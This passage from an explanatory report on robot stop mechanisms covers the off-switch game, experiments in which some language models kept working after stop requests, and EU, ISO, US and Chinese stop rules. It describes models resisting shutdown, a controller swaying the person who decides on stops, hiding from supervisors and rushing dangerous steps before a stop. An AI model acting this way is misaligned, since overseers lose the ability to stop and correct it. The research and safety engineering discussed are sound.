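Here, s measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises the advantage, provided the human is more willing to allow actions that are better for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error.

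Sometimes a robot should not wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then have no basis for choosing which actions to propose.

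Whether a planner calculates that a stop button is worth keeping also depends on the penalty its goal assigns to harm. In the earlier signal detection example, one movement in 10,000 was dangerous, and the worker missed 23 percent of the dangerous movements and stopped 1.2 percent of the safe ones. Suppose a safe movement adds 10 points and a dangerous one subtracts 10,000. The button then raises the average value of a movement from about 9.0 to about 9.6. But if the robot's goal subtracts only 10 for a dangerous movement, the planner will calculate that the same button lowers the average from about 10.0 to about 9.9.

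The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests by Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and one did so while steering a robot, according to Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*

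Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that some models resist shutdown but disputes that this makes a catastrophe likely. In the main experiment, a model that kept working would have caused no serious harm, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would do if people's lives were at stake. The evidence also comes from one study of one task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions.

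Clearer instructions can remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials once the instructions stated that shutdown took priority over the task. It still complied every time when the researchers told it that a newer model would replace it. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to ambiguity about which of two instructions to follow, and concluded that the original test was weak evidence of a drive to survive.

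A commenter on their article replied that this explanation concedes the main point, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is following exactly the reasoning that theorists had predicted. An explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning in one case without removing it from others that nobody thought to cover. One of the researchers answered that a reason tied to one task does not establish a general tendency towards self-preservation. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly concludes that existing tests cannot yet separate self-preservation from the effects of scenario design.

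Thorstad also questions the theory. A planner may prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, but the request is evidence that continuing could do harm. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when asked. The off-switch game is a numerical version of the same argument. The argument works only if the system gives weight to people's wishes, and Thorstad's opponents doubt that developers can reliably train systems to do so.

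Newer tests cover more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks and ran 63,000 trials with seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of trials, depending on the set of tasks. They could check a digital signature to confirm who had sent the request, but some kept working even after confirming the sender. When they gave a reason, they often said that the task took priority or was nearly finished.

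Non-compliance was usually higher when the models could not check the sender. The table gives results for five models on one set of tasks, including how often they obeyed a false stop request hidden in the files they were reading.

| Model | Did not comply, sender checkable | Did not comply, sender not checkable | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
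| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of this non-compliance is therefore reasonable caution about forged messages. The results weaken Thorstad's objection that the evidence comes from a single task. They do not weaken the objection about stakes, because the tasks were ordinary software jobs.

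A safety engineer can apply a lower threshold for concern than either side. Thorstad asks whether resistance could lead to an existential catastrophe, but a person beside a robot only needs to know whether it will stop. Even if the 3.6 percent failure rate, about one in 28, carried over to robots, it would fall in the range for SIL 1, the lowest grade. That is reason enough not to use a request to the model as an emergency stop, whatever causes the refusals.

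Training a model to be indifferent to shutdown has its own drawbacks. Thorstad discusses a method that rewards agents for having no preference between short and long runs. In a simple game where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, an agent trained this way presses it only about half the time, no matter how many coins it misses as a result. A robot trained like this might be as likely to let its battery run down as to recharge it.

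### What a hardware stop settles

A robot's controller cannot disable a hardware stop if the button cuts the motors' power through contacts that the controller cannot reach. Because this stop does not depend on the controller, engineers can rely on it without knowing whether a model is uncertain about its goals or why some models ignore shutdown requests.

The researchers who first defined the shutdown problem asked for more than a machine that tolerates being turned off. In their 2015 list, which Thorstad quotes, the machine should also not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and should preserve people's ability to correct it. Separate wiring does little to secure any of these, because the controller can still affect whether and when someone presses the button.

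A controller can influence the person who decides whether to stop it. People took longer to switch off the iCat robot when it had been helpful and polite. If developers reward a robot for avoiding stops, and reassuring explanations tend to prevent them, the robot may learn to give such explanations whether or not they are true. An interlock is a good defence against this because it acts without anyone's judgement.

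A mobile robot might also come to work mostly where shelves block the supervisor's view or where the nearest stop button is far away. A separate safety controller can keep it within a permitted area, and a wireless stop with a watchdog halts the robot if it leaves radio range.

Timing is harder to control, because a stop cannot undo what the robot has already done. One model in the tests by Biyani and colleagues treated a stop request about its budget as a reason to finish quickly. A robot that hurried like this could complete a dangerous step before anyone reached the button, or be holding a heavy load when the power went off. Speed limits enforced outside the model help, and so does an interlock that blocks irreversible steps until a person approves them.

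Planning around a stop can be useful. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a robot with a scheduled stop at 2 a.m. should put its work in order beforehand. To do that, it must take the stop into account, whereas safe interruptibility requires it to learn as if no more stops will come. They suggest that scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

A fall in the number of stops may therefore mean that the robot has become safer, or that it has learned to avoid the people and places that lead to stops. Managers can check by comparing the stop records with footage from fixed cameras that the robot does not control, and by having different people observe it at unannounced times. If the footage shows that dangerous movements have not become rarer, the robot has learned to avoid stops without becoming safer.

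## What standards and laws require

From 20 January 2027, European Union law will require some machines to keep records for the authorities. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and software makes its safety decisions, the machine must be able to record data on those decisions and keep the data for a year.

This duty comes from the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It will replace a 2006 directive that still governs new machines in December 2026.

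### Who has to comply with the Machinery Regulation

The regulation mainly binds manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. It does not cover cars, most aircraft, weapons or machines built for temporary laboratory research.

A factory can also become a manufacturer by changing a machine it already owns. Suppose a company puts a VLA in charge of an old welding arm, a change the arm's maker did not plan for. If this creates a new danger, and the company has to add a light curtain and alter the safety controls to deal with it, the regulation treats the change as a substantial modification. The company then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts of the machine it has affected.

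The regulation requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop. It exempts machines on which a stop would not lessen the risk, and portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. The stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, trigger protective movements. It must also halt connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, such as the motorised table in a welding cell.

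The regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could be dangerous. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command. These rules specify results rather than designs, and none explicitly requires an out-of-band stop. But separate hardware is probably the easiest way to prove that a learned controller cannot interfere with a stop.

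### Mobile machines and learned safeguards

The regulation's general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stops, do not apply to a mobile machine's travel. Separate rules cover braking. An autonomous machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or, in some cases, do both.

A remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see the machine's surroundings, directly or on a screen, while doing so. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is off. It also has to perform its safety functions by itself, even when carrying out the supervisor's commands. A driverless forklift should therefore not start if someone is standing in front of it, even if the supervisor commands it to.

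An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers of ordinary light curtains can do the assessment themselves if they fully follow the EU's listed standards. The independent assessment requirement covers a network that triggers a protective stop when it detects a person, but not a vision-language-action (VLA) model that only moves a robot arm.

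The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Many manufacturers train a network once and then leave it unchanged. On a narrow reading, such a network is not self-evolving, so many of the learned safeguards that the stricter assessment seems designed for would be exempt from it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee an AI system the act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves open how elaborate the stop must be.

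The rule was due to apply in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14.

| AI system | Start date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as safety components in electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
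| High-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through additions to the Machinery Regulation |

The European Commission still has to write those additions, which must reflect the AI Act's requirements and provide a consistent level of protection. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

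Older designs may be exempt from Article 14 for years. For example, a company that sells the first unit of a surgical robot before August 2028 can generally keep selling that model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. It may be hard to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change.

Many learned controllers may fall outside Article 14 and its equivalent for machinery. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs an independent assessment, and most robots do not need one. The strictest rules therefore apply more clearly to learned safeguards than to learned controllers.

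### Would a software stop comply?

Under the Machinery Regulation, software can be a safety component, so it can form part of an emergency stop. But the operator's control must be clearly visible and quick to reach, work in every operating mode, and stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it. A button on a tablet is unlikely to meet these conditions, because the tablet can lock, freeze or run out of battery. A spoken "stop" that a vision-language-action (VLA) model has to recognise would be worse, because it does not stay engaged and depends on the model it is supposed to stop.

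Article 14 is more permissive. It does not require the stop to stay engaged, to be independent or to meet a particular failure rate. For an AI system that helps run an electricity grid, a command that ends the program and returns control to conventional software could be enough.

The command still has to work, and models sometimes ignore stop requests. A command that makes the operating system end the program does not depend on the model's response. The machine may keep running after the program stops, however, if its motor controller keeps carrying out the last instruction it received, as the trash barrels' controller did. Since Article 14 requires a safe state, a provider should have to address that too.

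### ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robots

Neither EU law specifies how often a stop may fail. Manufacturers find such figures in standards. ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025.

The previous edition required PL d for a robot's safety functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition sets a separate default for each function, with PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop. At the weak end of each grade, PL c allows about three times as many dangerous failures as PL d. The lower grade suits the emergency stop's role as a backup, but a worker who presses the button because the light curtain has failed may be relying on the less dependable stop.

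Designers can choose a different grade if they carry out a more detailed risk assessment. Sources disagree on how binding the defaults are. IBF Solutions calls the annex that contains them informative, but IDEC's *ISO 10218 updates* lists it as normative, which would make it part of the requirements.

ISO (2025) limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public. The part on robots has clauses on cybersecurity and stopping distance, but none with AI or machine learning in the heading. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" because a company can validate only a particular application as collaborative, not the robot alone. This is demanding for a general-purpose robot that learns new jobs, since each job could need its own validation.

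Following an ISO standard is voluntary, but once the EU lists the standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed the new edition on 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive. The same decision repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027. Unless the Commission also lists the standard under the new regulation, the presumption will last only four and a half months.

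### The humanoid standard

No published ISO standard properly covers a humanoid robot in a factory. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. The standard had reached the committee draft stage by mid-2026. The draft does not cover robots in homes, flying robots, or robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

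Work on a dedicated standard for humanoid robots began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. The *Wall Street Journal*'s article in Mint also gives mid-2028 as the expected publication date. Until then, manufacturers that sell humanoids in Europe have to show compliance with the Machinery Regulation without a dedicated standard to follow.

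### Rules and guidance in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's Machinery Regulation, which mainly binds manufacturers. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules that mainly bind employers, such as those on machine guarding and lockout, and on employers' duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

American companies also use a national version of ISO 10218, called R15.06. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported in February that an R15.06 update based on the new ISO edition was due that year, and the industry association A3 has since published it. The standard is voluntary, but inspectors can use it as evidence that an industry knew about a hazard.

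*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the main federal document on AI in power stations, waterworks and similar plants, and it is advisory. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued it on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries.

CISA and its partners warn in joint guidance that a model of an industrial process can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. A model that was accurate when engineers approved it may slowly become wrong as pumps wear and raw materials change, and this is hard to notice if each change is small. The guidance also calls for human participation in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and detection of unusual behaviour, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. Unlike an EU regulation,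 the guidance creates no legal duty to adopt these measures.

### Driverless cars in California and China

California's AB 1777 law, in force since July 2026, requires driverless car companies to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services and to fit each car with a two-way voice link to remote staff. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

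This should help in an emergency like the San Francisco blackout, when the mayor struggled to reach Waymo. But the message does little about cars that have already stalled, because they can't drive away.

Trial guidelines issued by China's Ministry of Transport in 2023 allow fully driverless taxis to operate in approved areas if there is at least one remote safety operator for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 operators on duty instead of about 70. That many operators would be more than enough to prevent the backlog in the earlier power-cut example.

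More staff would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars had indeed lost contact with Baidu's servers. A 2022 regulation in the city of Shenzhen addresses such failures more directly. It requires a faulty driverless car to be able to switch on its hazard lights and park where it does not obstruct traffic, or reduce the danger in another way, such as by slowing down or letting someone take over remotely. A car that simply stopped in the middle lane of a ring road would probably not comply, but the regulation does not apply in Wuhan.

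### Do stop rules suit machines that balance or fly?

Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the *Wall Street Journal* that the usual emergency stop does not suit a humanoid, which can fall and crush someone if it loses power.

ISO's emergency-stop standard allows only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off, but the emergency-stop clause in the EU's Machinery Regulation does not mention cutting power. The clause forbids a stop that creates additional risks and allows protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel before its motors switch off.

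Two other clauses are harder for humanoids to meet. A power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a machine must be stable enough not to fall. A stop button cannot keep a two-legged robot upright after its battery fails. Where current technology cannot fully achieve the regulation's aims, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. For now, that probably means barriers or a safety distance that keeps people clear of a falling robot.

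Lawmakers can adapt a stop to the machine, as the EU has done for drones. Class C5 drones may fly in populated areas above ground that is clear of bystanders. The EU requires them to have a way for the pilot to end the flight independently of the automatic flight control. It must force the drone to descend and prevent it from continuing sideways under power. Like a conventional emergency stop, it is independent, but it brings the drone down in a controlled area instead of bringing it to a standstill.

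### Do oversight rules expect too much of people?

The opposite criticism is that a legal right to press a button is of little use if nobody can press it in time. According to a summary on HumanXAI (2026), a website on AI oversight, the legal scholar Melanie Fink argues in an analysis of Article 14 that limited attention and automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) make human oversight less effective.

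Article 14 addresses part of this problem by requiring providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. But awareness does not make people react faster, and in the fatal Uber crash the alert came too late for even an operator who knew about automation bias to brake in time. Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could insist on an automatic stop where people are too slow. It does not set a time limit for deciding when people are too slow.

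The Machinery Regulation relies less on human vigilance than the AI Act's oversight rules do. It requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, treats the emergency stop as a backup, and requires autonomous mobile machines to perform their own safety functions. When the Commission adds the AI Act's oversight rules to this regulation, it could keep human intervention as the backup by requiring an automatic safeguard wherever a person would have to react within a second or two. If it copies Article 14 without that requirement, a manufacturer might argue that a trained supervisor with a stop button is enough protection.
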